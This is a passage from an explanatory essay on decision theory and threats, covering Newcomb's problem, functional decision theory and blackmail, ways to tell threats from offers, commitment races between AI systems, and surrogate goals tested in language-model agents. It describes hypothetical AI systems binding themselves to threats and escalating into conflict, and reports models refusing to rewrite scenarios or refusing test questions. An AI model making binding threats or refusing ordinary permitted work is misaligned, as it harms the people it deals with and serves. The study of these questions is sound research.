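Newcomb's problem is the standard illustration. A predictor who is right 99% of the time offers you a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. She has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. An evidential agent expects $990,000 from taking only the closed box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes only the closed box. A causal agent takes both, because the closed box is already full or empty and the extra $1,000 is there either way. A functional agent takes only the closed box, because it supposes that the prediction would probably have matched whatever its decision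 procedure recommended.

### A demand from a predictor

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) contains the best-known application to threats. A blackmailer has information that would do $1,000,000 of damage to each of you if published. She has written a program that, once started, will publish it unless you pay her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program herself. She doesn't want to expose herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that you will pay, and she is a perfect predictor. You then receive a letter telling you that the program is running.

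A causal agent pays, because it now has to choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. An evidential agent also pays, because once the letter has arrived, paying is associated with the smaller loss. The blackmailer can foresee both decisions, so she has a strong incentive to blackmail these agents. Both would have paid beforehand for a way to commit to refusing.

A functional agent refuses to pay because the blackmailer predicts what its procedure recommends. If the procedure recommends paying, the agent loses $1,000. If it recommends refusing, she never starts the program and the agent loses nothing. An updateless agent also refuses, because it compares the two policies from its position before the letter came. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of their theory that chooses among policies, though they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

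An agent that refuses never receives a letter from a perfect predictor. But suppose the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. The policy of refusing then loses $900 on average, against $1,000 for paying. The functional agent therefore refuses even with the letter in its hand, knowing that the prediction was wrong and that it is about to lose $1,000,000. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would lose $1,100 on average, and the agent would pay. (The paper prints this second figure as 0.011%, evidently a slip, since the break-even rate is 0.1%.)

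That break-even rate equals Ellsberg's critical risk. Ellsberg's target compares it with the chance of being punished after refusing, while the functional target compares it with the chance that a refuser is threatened in the first place. With the threat game's payoffs, the functional target would refuse as long as fewer than 20% of refusers were threatened by mistake.

Causal and evidential agents act differently in another case from the same paper. You hear a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage to your house. An honest predictor sends you a letter asking for $1,000, but only if you have no termites and will pay, or have termites and won't. An evidential agent pays, because once it has the letter, paying is proof that the house has no termites. Causal and functional agents refuse, because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If the chance of termites is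 1%, an agent that pays loses $990 more on average than one that refuses, and has termites just as often. The letter isn't a threat, since its sender does nothing to the house, but the case shows how an evidential agent can lose money to somebody who only chooses which news to send.

### The threatener's side

In the blackmail case a program carries out the threat, so the blackmailer never has to decide whether to go through with it. In the threat game the threatener does have to decide. Suppose the target predicts with accuracy a whether the threatener would carry out the threat after a refusal, and complies exactly when it predicts that the threatener would. For a threatener disposed to carry out its threats, a is therefore the chance of compliance, and its expected utility is the earlier 15p − 5 with a in place of p:

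15a − 5

A threatener disposed to back down gets 10 when the target wrongly fears it, and nothing otherwise:

10(1 − a)

The first is larger when a is above 0.6.

| Accuracy of the prediction | Disposed to carry out the threat | Disposed to back down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

At an accuracy of 0.5, the target's predictions are no better than chance, so a bluffer gets as much compliance as a threatener who carries out its threats, and does better because it never punishes anyone. Carrying out threats does better than bluffing only if the accuracy exceeds (G + L)/(2G + L), where G is the threatener's gain from compliance and L is its loss from punishing. This threshold rises with L. For a gain of 10 and a loss of 1,000, it is about 0.99.

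A functional or updateless threatener makes this comparison even after the target has refused. At an accuracy of 0.9, one target in ten wrongly expects the threatener to back down, and so refuses. The threatener then carries out the threat and loses 5, because the disposition to do so has an expected utility of 8.5, compared with 1 for the disposition to back down. A causal maximiser compares −5 with 0 and backs down. An evidential maximiser also backs down, because once it knows the target has refused, carrying out the threat is not evidence of any outcome better than −5.

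A causal maximiser would adopt the same disposition if it could do so before the target made its prediction, since at an accuracy of 0.9 this would raise its expected utility by 7.5. But as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a causal agent sees no reason to change for the sake of predictions that others have already made. If the target decided last year after studying the threatener's record, a causal threatener would keep its current disposition and back down, while a functional one would still punish.

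All this takes the target's rule as given, and the rule isn't always sensible. A target with these payoffs should comply whenever it thinks the chance of punishment is above 0.2. If a fifth of all threateners are punishers, it should follow its prediction at any accuracy above 0.5. If half of them are, it should do so only at an accuracy above 0.8. Below that, even a threatener that looks likely to back down is too dangerous to refuse, and bluffers profit from the company they keep. A target might also refuse whatever it predicts. A functional threatener that knew this would back down like a causal one, because its disposition to punish would bring no compliance. (Which side gets to fix its policy first is a separate problem.)

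### Schwarz's criticism

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls the theory's advice about blackmail insane. He had refereed the paper proposing the theory for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. In his version of the case, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and you are certain that you will never face anything similar again, so refusing can't protect you later. An agent that follows the theory still refuses, because agents that refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it.

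The same objection applies with more force to a threatener whose target has refused. A threatener disposed to punish meets a refusal only when the target has predicted wrongly. Its reason for punishing was supposed to be the match between its disposition and the target's choice, but that match has failed whenever it has to punish. A functional decision theorist can reply that the threatener can't make an exception for failed predictions. The target is predicting what the threatener does after a refusal, and for a threatener that punishes, every refusal is a failed prediction, so a threatener that made the exception would always back down.

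Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to results, arguing that agents who follow functional decision theory end up with more utility. They add that anyone, whatever theory they hold, would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed this one. Parfit's reply to Gauthier, that a belief can be useful without being true, also applies to the daughter's belief in the theory.

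Schwarz also doubts the results themselves. Among agents who have already received the blackmailer's demand, those who pay do far better. Refusers may do better over a whole life, because they receive fewer demands. A reader objected that if the predictor is perfect, the cases in which functional agents lose are impossible, and if it is imperfect, those cases are rarer than the ones in which they win. Schwarz agreed that selfish functional agents often do better on average. But he would judge a theory by how well its followers handle each problem, however they came to face it, and he admits he can't prove this is the better test.

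Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim for functional decision theory to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. They know of no fair problem in which the theory loses, though they haven't managed to define fairness exactly. Schwarz describes a man who knows that having a child would make him miserable, and who has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. The theory therefore tells him to have the child, and he has a much worse life than he would if he followed causal decision theory.

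Schwarz points out that a causal agent proud enough to prefer ruin to paying would also resist blackmail, just as a vengeful threatener carries out its threats. Such agents differ from functional agents when nobody has predicted them, because a vengeful threatener still punishes the target while a functional one backs down. The functional threatener therefore avoids some pointless losses, but only if it can tell whether the target's choice depended on a prediction.

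The most technical objection concerns what functional agents have to suppose. If a procedure in fact recommends refusing, supposing that it recommends paying is like supposing that a correct sum had a different answer. Schwarz points out that in mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so the agent could conclude that the blackmailer would have done anything. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people reason comfortably about mathematical claims that may turn out to be impossible. They accept that they have no general method for doing this, and call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The threat game uses the accuracy a in place of such a method. Without that number, there is no agreed way to calculate the value of a threatener's disposition when the target understands the threatener only roughly.

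### A theory of commitment

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, a post on the online forum where writers developed many of these ideas, attempts to keep the functional theory's advice while dropping the claim that following it is rational. If a near-perfect predictor might threaten to publish something embarrassing unless you pay $100, everyone agrees that you should bind yourself beforehand to refuse. The post proposes making a general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. On this view, decision theory is about which choices are rational, while functional decision theorists have been studying which commitments to make. It also implies that a threatener that punishes a refusal is keeping a useful commitment but choosing irrationally, much as Kavka and Lewis thought.

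The post tests this on a case adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. You must take one of two transparent boxes. The left one contains a live bomb, and the right one will only cover your living room in glitter. A long-dead predictor, who erred once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there after predicting you would take the right box. A functional agent takes the left box and burns to death, because in almost every case this policy would have led the predictor to leave that box empty, and the agent would have avoided the glitter.

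A threatener can face the same kind of choice. If the target's predictions are 99.9% accurate, a disposition to carry out the apocalyptic threat that Gauthier came to reject still has an expected utility of 8.99, compared with 0.01 for a disposition to back down. A threatener who follows functional decision theory would therefore carry it out.

The paper does not ultimately accept the commitment view, on the grounds that nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions. The view also assumes that people can bind themselves just by resolving to, and the paper concedes that only experience could show whether anyone would keep such a resolution with a bomb in front of them. The two views recommend the same acts, so the choice between them does not affect forecasts of what an agent will do after a refusal. They differ on whether an agent is still maximising expected utility when it punishes.

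### Threateners that ignore predictions

Functional decision theory doesn't recommend refusing every threat. If a threatener would make the threat whatever the target's disposition, a disposition to refuse doesn't prevent it. Suppose that a fraction f of threateners ignore predictions, threaten everybody and always punish refusals, while the rest threaten only those they correctly predict will comply. A target that complies loses 10 to either kind. A target that refuses is threatened only by the first kind and loses 50 when punished, or 50f on average, so refusing is the better policy if f is below 0.2. A target that can tell the two kinds apart should give in to the first and refuse the second.

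Threateners then have a reason to look as if they ignore predictions. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, another LessWrong post, recommends treating even a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, so that people throw fewer stones at you. A commenter objected that a driver would swerve to avoid a boulder, so agents gain by resembling boulders. The reply was that you should swerve for natural boulders, but not for one that somebody sent to influence you, or for an agent that turned itself into one because it expected people to swerve. Another commenter thought that firms already send boulders, such as customer service staff with no authority to negotiate.

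The reply is consistent, but it requires the target to know why the threatener is unresponsive. A target that mistakes a natural boulder for one that someone sent loses 50 instead of 10.

*Iran and FDT* applies the point to states. Its author thinks Iran comes closest to being a state that never gives in, and that decades of sanctions and bombing have left it much worse off than it could have been. Past refusals lose much of their deterrent value because American administrations change every four or eight years, and a new one may expect to succeed where its predecessors failed. The author also attributes Iran's refusals to domestic politics more than to deliberate policy. A commenter replied that the theory recommends refusal only against opponents who simulate you well and act on the simulation, which "almost never applies". If so, Iran's experience is evidence against the slogan "never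 give in" more than against the theory, but the theory is then of little use for threats between states.

### Telling a threat from an offer

A target that refused every unwelcome demand would also refuse to pay its mortgage, and the bank would take its house. To refuse only threats, it needs a way to distinguish them from other demands. The payoffs after a demand aren't enough, because "pay me or I will blow up your car" and "pay me or I will keep my goods" both leave the target choosing between paying and something worse.

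The usual answer compares the demand with a default, or baseline. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* describes blackmail as a situation where both of your options are worse for you than the default, and the blackmailer prefers one of them. In a trade, both sides do better than the default. The post calls this use of a default puzzling, because the default can no longer happen once somebody has made a demand. It suggests that "blackmail" may just be the label people's minds attach to demands they have already decided to resist.

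Even if the default matters, people disagree about what it is. A stranger who will save a drowning child only for $1,000 is offering a service if the default is that he does nothing, but most people would call it extortion because he ought to save the child anyway. In *Semi open thread blackmail*, a commenter describes a couple dividing the housework. "Unless you do the dishes, I won't do the laundry" is a threat if the speaker always does the laundry, and an ordinary proposal if nobody has settled who does it. The two farmers in Gauthier's example could disagree in the same way. If the default is that both maintain the lane, her warning that she will let it fall into ruin is a reply to his breach. If neither owes the other anything, he is merely ending a favour and she is threatening him.

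The default also does not necessarily correspond to what is fair. *Extortion and trade negotiations* notes that, depending on the default, many of the boycotts of the American civil rights movement would count as extortion, although the boycotters were demanding fair treatment. A later post, *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, repeats the view that extortion differs little from an offer of trade except in the default.

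Some LessWrong commenters prefer to identify threats by asking what the other side would do if you were a rock, unable to respond to incentives. Suppose a carmaker has agreed to build you a car for £100. Black paint costs him £1 and green paint £150, and the contract doesn't mention colour. He says he will paint the car green, which you would hate, unless you pay another £10. If you were a rock, he would use the cheaper black paint, so this is a threat. A bank would still repossess a rock's house if the rock stopped paying, so foreclosure isn't a threat. But it is unclear what counts as a rock. One commenter imagines a rock that automatically offers £10 whenever someone mentions green paint.

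Under a similar test, which resembles Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings, a demand is a threat only if the speaker would be worse off punishing a refusal than never having made the demand. A landlord who evicts a tenant for not paying can let the flat to somebody else. A city collects money by fining drivers, but imprisoning them would be expensive, so prison looks more like a threat than a fine does. A government may still gain from punishing one offender, though, if that deters others.

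The table compares these tests on several cases.

| Demand | Threat by the default test? | Threat by the rock and loss tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay £10 or the car will be green | Yes, if the default is a black car | Yes |
| Pay the mortgage or lose the house | Yes, if the default is keeping it | No |
| Pay $1,000 or the child drowns | Only if the default is a rescue | Only if the speaker would rather save the child |
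| Pay $50,000 or a tabloid gets your letters for $100,000 | Yes, if the default is silence | No |
| Pay or your car explodes, from someone who enjoys explosions | Yes | No |

The last two rows are a problem for the rock and loss tests, because nearly everyone would call those demands blackmail or extortion. Refusing also achieves least in these cases, since the speaker would carry out the threat anyway. If these tests were the only protection, threateners could defeat them by learning to enjoy explosions. One commenter answers that nobody would acquire such a taste unless he expected people to give in to it, so the target should also refuse anyone who has acquired it. To do so, the target has to investigate where the threatener's preferences came from.

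A functional or updateless agent could compare its policies directly, without deciding what counts as a threat. It pays the mortgage because refusing wouldn't stop banks from foreclosing, but it refuses the carmaker because refusing does discourage demands like his. Another commenter said that you want a trader to choose you and a threatener to choose someone else. Comparing policies is probably the most useful of the tests, but the agent still has to know what the other side would have done if the agent's policy had been different, and nobody yet knows how to calculate that in general.

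Two parties can also disagree about which of them is making a threat. When firefighters strike, the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public. Each will see the other's demand as a threat, so if both have a policy of refusing threats, neither will give way.

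## When both sides commit

A target can use a commitment device too. For example, a family might put its money in a trust whose trustees have no power to pay a ransom. A kidnapper who learns of this in time has nothing to gain by threatening the family. But if each side commits without knowing that the other has, the kidnapper carries out his threat and gets no ransom, which is the worst outcome for both.

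### Two kinds of equilibrium

The table shows the threat game when a threatener that makes a threat is certain to carry it out after a refusal.

| | Target would comply | Target would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener binds itself and threatens | 10, −10 | −5, −50 |
| Threatener makes no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium, the threatener makes the threat and the target complies.

In the other kind of equilibrium, the threatener makes no threat, because the target would comply with a probability of at most 1/3, and a binding threat benefits the threatener only if that probability is above 1/3. The target has no reason to change its plan, because it faces no threat.

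Expected utility maximisation doesn't determine which of these equilibria occurs. The threatener should threaten if a refusal is less than 2/3 likely, but expected utility maximisation doesn't determine the probability of a refusal.

Selten's stricter test, which allows for a small chance of mistakes, seems to favour the threatener, but only if the threatener can't see the target's plan before deciding what to do. Suppose a threatener that means to keep quiet makes the threat by accident one time in a hundred. A target that would comply loses 0.1 on average, and one that would refuse loses 0.5, so the target should plan to comply. But if the threatener can see the plan, a target that plans to comply will receive a threat every time and lose 10, while a target that has visibly bound itself to refuse still loses only 0.5 on average.

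When commitments are visible, whichever side commits first has the advantage. Committing first gains the threatener 10 or saves the target 10.

### How two maximisers reach the worst outcome

Suppose instead that neither side can see whether the other has already bound itself. The threatener thinks there is a 50% chance that the target is bound to refuse, and expects it to comply otherwise. Making a binding threat is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the threatener makes one.

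The target thinks there is a 10% chance that the threatener is already bound to carry out its threat. If the threatener isn't bound, the target expects it to check for a commitment to refuse and to threaten only a target that would comply. Binding itself to refuse therefore has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−50) = −5 for the target, compared with −10 for remaining willing to comply, so the target binds itself. But the threatener is in fact already bound, so it carries out the threat, with a payoff of −5 for itself and −50 for the target.

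Both sides maximised expected utility. The threatener would have made the same choice as long as it put the chance of facing a committed refuser below 2/3, and the target would have done so as long as it put the chance of facing a committed threatener below 0.2.

Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, treats this kind of failure as central to explaining why expected utility maximisers might fight. (AGIs, or artificial general intelligences, are AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level.) Clifton builds on Fearon's explanations of war, in which private information causes some fights and others happen because the parties cannot bind themselves to a peaceful settlement. Machines that could inspect each other's code and make binding promises might avoid many fights of both kinds.

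Even such machines would still risk making incompatible commitments, because an agent may have to commit before it knows what others have committed to. Clifton warns that making commitments more credible could increase the losses from conflict by encouraging agents to bind themselves to threats more often. Equilibrium analysis in game theory excludes these cases because it assumes that each player correctly anticipates the others' strategies, but an agent can maximise expected utility without doing so.

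An obvious precaution is to check whether the other side has committed before committing oneself. A threatener that could check secretly would threaten only the half of targets that comply, and its expected utility would rise from 2.5 to 5. But if targets knew that it always checked, they would all bind themselves to refuse, and it would get nothing. Similarly, if threateners know that a target checks whether they are bound and complies if they are, they have a strong reason to bind themselves.

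Each side therefore wants its own strategy to influence the other's, without being influenced in return. This casts doubt on the idea that sophisticated agents can deter threats simply by refusing them. An updateless target can reason that refusing whatever happens will discourage threats, but by the same reasoning an updateless threatener can decide to threaten whatever happens, to encourage compliance. Something other than the payoffs might favour one side. Targets could agree among themselves to refuse, for instance, but threateners may have advantages of their own.

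### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what may happen when agents understand the value of committing first. Kokotajlo considers agents that, much like act-by-act maximisers, choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

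An agent loses the race to commit first once it has learned about the other's commitment and starts adapting to it, regardless of which of them commits earlier in time. It can learn about the commitment by observing it or by thinking hard enough about what the other is likely to do, so it has a reason to commit before it has thought very much. All the agents would be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

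In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to get. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war, although each was only trying to protect itself.

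The two rules can easily produce different splits. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units of energy, each values every unit equally, and B can't use more than 5. Nash's rule of maximising the product of their gains gives each of them 5. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each gets two-thirds of its maximum, which is 6.67 for A and 3.33 for B. If A insists on 6.67 and B insists on 5, together they demand 11.67 units when only 10 are available.

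People seldom get into fights like this, but Kokotajlo doubts that this should reassure us much about machines. A person can't easily make a lifelong commitment on a whim, while a program might do it by changing its code. As a toddler, one of his friends used to tell her parents she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't bind herself to do it. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on them.

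*CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives a simpler case. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but neither can immediately verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before they find out. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the two demands turned out to be incompatible, but a rival that knew this could safely demand more, so each has a reason to make its demand unconditional.

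*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, is more hopeful. It argues that agents are under no great time pressure, because they can refuse to look at each other's commitments until they have chosen their own. It recommends that they make moderate demands and punish excessive ones in proportion. Suppose two agents each demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then a further 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, wasting only 6% of the pie.

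The waste grows quickly as the combined demands rise further above what is available. Under the same kind of rule, two demands of 60% would leave each side with 20%, and two demands of two-thirds would leave nothing for either side.

Days after publishing the argument, its author noticed a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might gain by adding an exception, under which it gives way to any opponent that bound itself without knowing about the exception. The exception doesn't seem to encourage such opponents, since they didn't know about it. But if agents adopt it, opponents gain by binding themselves in ignorance, and the race may start again. The author now defends the scheme mainly as a way to stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

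### Games that commitments don't change

In some games, the ability to commit makes no difference. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study irrevocable commitments that can depend on other players' commitments. Smart contracts, which are publicly readable programs that run automatically on a blockchain, can work this way. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient if such commitments, made in any order, leave its subgame-perfect payoffs unchanged. The threat game isn't resilient, because a threatener that commits first gets 10 instead of 0.

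One of their examples is a system for online sales. Suppose an item priced at 6 is worth 10 to the buyer. The buyer and the seller each put down a deposit of 3. The seller sends either the right item or a wrong one, and the buyer accepts it or disputes it. A program checks any disputed item, and whoever was at fault loses their deposit. Without commitments, the seller sends the right item, and the buyer accepts it and gains 4.

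Suppose the seller commits to sending the wrong item unless the buyer has committed to disputing the right one. If the buyer obeys, he gets the item but loses his deposit, so he gains only 1. If he doesn't, he gets a refund and gains nothing. He therefore obeys. The threat is costly because the seller would lose her own deposit by carrying it out.

The threat works only because the buyer can also bind himself. Otherwise he would accept the right item when it arrived, and the seller could not make him dispute it. So being able to commit can leave a target worse off. The example is somewhat artificial, though, because the seller makes no more money from the false dispute than from an honest sale. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that an indifferent seller will choose to harm the buyer.

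They find that a similar system is resilient if an outside arbiter, who sometimes makes mistakes, settles disputes. The arbiter might rule against the seller in a false dispute, so she has no reason to provoke one. A designer can therefore sometimes remove the opportunity for threats by changing the rules. But they prove that checking whether a game is resilient is computationally intractable in general, although they give an efficient method for games with two players who see every move.

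### Complying some of the time

When the rules can't be changed, a target might do better by sometimes giving in than by always refusing. The LessWrong post that recommended treating a stone like any other threatener suggests giving in as often as possible without making threats worthwhile for the threatener.

In one version of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. If neither swerves, each gets −100. If one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0. They could do better by tossing a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 2. If one driver ignores this fair solution and commits to driving straight, the other should swerve with a probability of 97%. The committed driver then gets 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85 on average, slightly less than he would have got from the coin toss. The other driver averages −3.97, which is far better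 than the −100 he would get by never swerving.

In the threat game, the fair outcome is presumably that nobody makes a threat, which is worth 0 to the threatener. The target should therefore comply slightly less than 1/3 of the time, so that the expected value of a binding threat is below 0 for the threatener. A threatener that understands this has no reason to threaten.

If a threatener is bound anyway, the target expects to lose about 36.7, which is less than the 50 it would lose by always refusing but much more than the 10 it would lose by always complying. The policy works so much better in Chicken because a crash is so bad for the committed driver that even a small risk of one takes away his gain. Discouraging a threatener that loses only 5 by punishing takes a much higher chance of refusal. Partial compliance therefore helps least when the threatener loses little by carrying out the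 threat.

The target also has to know the threatener's payoffs. The post advises a target that knows nothing about them to refuse. The target must be able to stick to its policy too, because an act-by-act maximiser would always comply once a bound threatener had made its demand.

The most serious problem is that the threatener may have committed before it learned of the policy. In a 2026 discussion below the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, the post's defender argued that smart agents would solve the problem this way. The agenda's author replied that a threat may be a mistake against this target and still have been a reasonable bet for a threatener that expected a different policy. For example, suppose half of all targets always comply and the other half comply 1/3 of the time. A threatener that can't tell them apart gets compliance two-thirds of the time, so a binding threat is worth 5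 on average. The careful targets then receive as many threats as the others and suffer the punishment two times out of three.

### Committing to a bargaining rule

The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda proposes "careful commitments". When two agents want the same prize, each could demand all of it and commit to punishing the other for refusing. Under a careful commitment, each instead commits to punishing the other only if the other rejects a particular split.

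To decide whether this is better, an agent has to estimate what it would get from the original contest. The agenda suggests using the equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. In the game of Chicken above, each driver would then go straight with probability 5/104 (about 4.8%) and expect a payoff of about −0.05. Both drivers would do better with a weighted coin toss to decide who swerves, as long as each had between about a 16% and an 84% chance of going straight. Both therefore have a reason to prefer the careful commitment, and if they choose the same split, neither has to punish the other.

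Many splits could serve as the agreement, so the drivers may commit to different ones. If one commits to a fair coin and the other to a coin that favours himself, each has promised to drive straight unless the other accepts his terms. The agenda describes the scheme as brittle for this reason. It can fail if the agents use different bargaining rules, or the same rule with slightly different estimates of the payoffs.

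They suggest committing to a longer procedure, such as taking turns to make offers. Clifton similarly proposes a series of fallbacks, in which agents whose commitments clash try a second way of bargaining, then a third. The fallbacks give them more chances to agree, but they must share some procedure, and each may hold out for more at the first stage if it knows that failure there is harmless.

In the threat game, a careful commitment also rewards the threatener. With the earlier estimates, the threatener expected 2.5 from binding itself and the target expected −5. If the demand is for money that both value equally, a payment of 4 would be better for both than the gamble. But a target known to pay 4 to avoid a gamble gives other people a reason to create one, so it may prefer not to bargain over threats at all.

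### Surrogate goals

A different approach is to accept that some threats will fail and try to make the failures harmless. The target gives itself, or an agent acting for it, a surrogate goal, which draws threats away from what the target really values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

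Suppose the target employs an agent that hates seeing the threatener burn its own money exactly as much as the target hates the original punishment. The threatener would lose 4.9 by burning the money, slightly less than the 5 it would lose by carrying out the original threat.

| Threat | If the agent complies | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The original punishment | 10, −10 | −5, −50 |
| Burning money | 10, −10 | −4.9, 0 |

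The agent treats both threats as if they would lose it 50, so it is equally likely to give in to either. The threatener therefore does slightly better by threatening to burn money. If both sides have committed and the threat fails, the threatener gets −4.9 instead of −5, and the target gets 0 instead of −50. The target still loses 10 whenever its agent gives in, so a surrogate goal does not prevent successful extortion.

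This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The two sides don't have to agree on what is fair, which is an advantage over careful commitments.

But the target is tempted to cheat. Burnt money does it no harm, so it would like its agent to refuse every threat of this kind. If the threatener suspects this, it will go back to the original threat.

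Timing matters for a similar reason. If the target adopts the surrogate goal first, the agent that later decides how firmly to refuse will care about the consequences. If it instead makes that decision once it knows that failure will be harmless, it may refuse more firmly, and a threatener that foresees this may not cooperate. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still working out which conditions a threatener would insist on.

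The target could also adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, then a third. The threatener has to lose slightly less from a failed threat against each new goal than against the previous one. If that loss fell from 5 to 4, the threatener would need a 29% chance of compliance to break even instead of 33%, so more threats would be worth making.

AI developers might rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid a system from changing its values without human approval, but there might be no human available to approve a surrogate goal when the system needs one. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, sets out plans for testing whether AI models reason in ways that would rule out such options.

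#### Tests in language-model agents

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In a second version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A good method should make the model equally likely to give in to both threats. The model should ignore a third version, in which the threatener would spend the money on something pointless, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

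They compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** They trained the model further on examples, so that it would respond to a threat to burn money as it had responded to the ordinary threat.
- **Three steps:** They asked the model whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, they asked the model to rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and then to respond to the rewritten version. Each step was a separate conversation.
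- **Three steps with a trained translator:** They used the same procedure, but fine-tuned the model that did the rewriting.

Keeping the conversations separate addresses the target's temptation to cheat. A model may be less likely to give in if its conversation shows that the threatener will only burn money, but the conversation in the last step contains only an ordinary threat.

Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. For fine-tuning, they trained GPT-3.5 on 69 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 32. Fine-tuning came closest to matching the responses to ordinary threats, the three-step method was a close second, and prompting did much worse. This ranking held for all the models they tried. With GPT-3.5, however, the three-step method produced usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused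 to rewrite the threat.

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether the methods changed how the models treated burning money when nobody was making a threat. In 1,216 such scenarios, the three-step method changed the models' choices by at most about 1–5%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%, and prompting by slightly over 5% when the models reasoned before answering and more than 10% when they answered immediately. Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus noticeably worse at standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore favour the three-step method overall.

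In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues added instructions to correct both problems. They also limited the models to giving in or refusing. If the restaurant owner's agent could answer the rumours with an advertising campaign, for example, it would be unclear what the matching response to burnt money should be.

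The results are good evidence that a developer can make a model treat two threats alike, even with models that were already old when the paper appeared. But all the threats were written in advance, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal. The experiment doesn't show whether a real threatener would switch to the harmless threat.

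## Objections to the probabilities and utilities that the calculation needs

A threatener that can bind itself should do so if it thinks the chance of compliance is above 1/3, and a target should comply if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 0.2. To use these rules, each side needs a probability for what the other will do and a utility for every outcome. Some critics doubt that anyone can have such numbers for a thinking opponent or an unprecedented war. Others accept the numbers but think expected utility combines them wrongly.

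### Predicting someone who is predicting you

Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, contrasts estimating the probability of a rational opponent's choice with estimating the chance of rain in Norwich ten days from now. A meteorologist has climate records, current measurements and a theory of how the weather develops. Other experts may disagree with her estimate, but she can explain how she reached it. A player has no such evidence if all he knows is that he and his opponent are perfectly rational and know this about each other. He has to deduce what the opponent will do, and that depends on what the opponent expects him to do.

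When both sides can commit in secret, whether each side should bind itself depends on how likely it thinks it is that the other already has. The threatener therefore has to estimate the target's estimate of what the threatener has done, which depends on the target's view of the threatener's estimate, and so on, so the deduction may never end. Sugden concludes that treating a rational opponent's acts like the weather is a fundamental error.

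Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe a practical version of the problem. Suppose an agency ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attackers learn the ranking. They avoid the top two, because the agency may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because those would probably fail. The middle attack becomes the most likely, so the ranking is wrong because the attackers read it. If they instead choose whichever attack the agency thinks most likely to succeed, any ranking will prove correct, even a random one.

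Keeping the estimates secret is not enough. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an unprepared defender. The defender can prepare for one attack, which would reduce the deaths from it to 100,000, or for both, which would reduce the deaths from either to 200,000. The defender might prepare only for B, since it looks better for the attackers. But if the attackers can find out beforehand whether B would work, and will switch to A if it wouldn't, preparing only for B saves 540,000 lives on average, while preparing for both saves 576,000.

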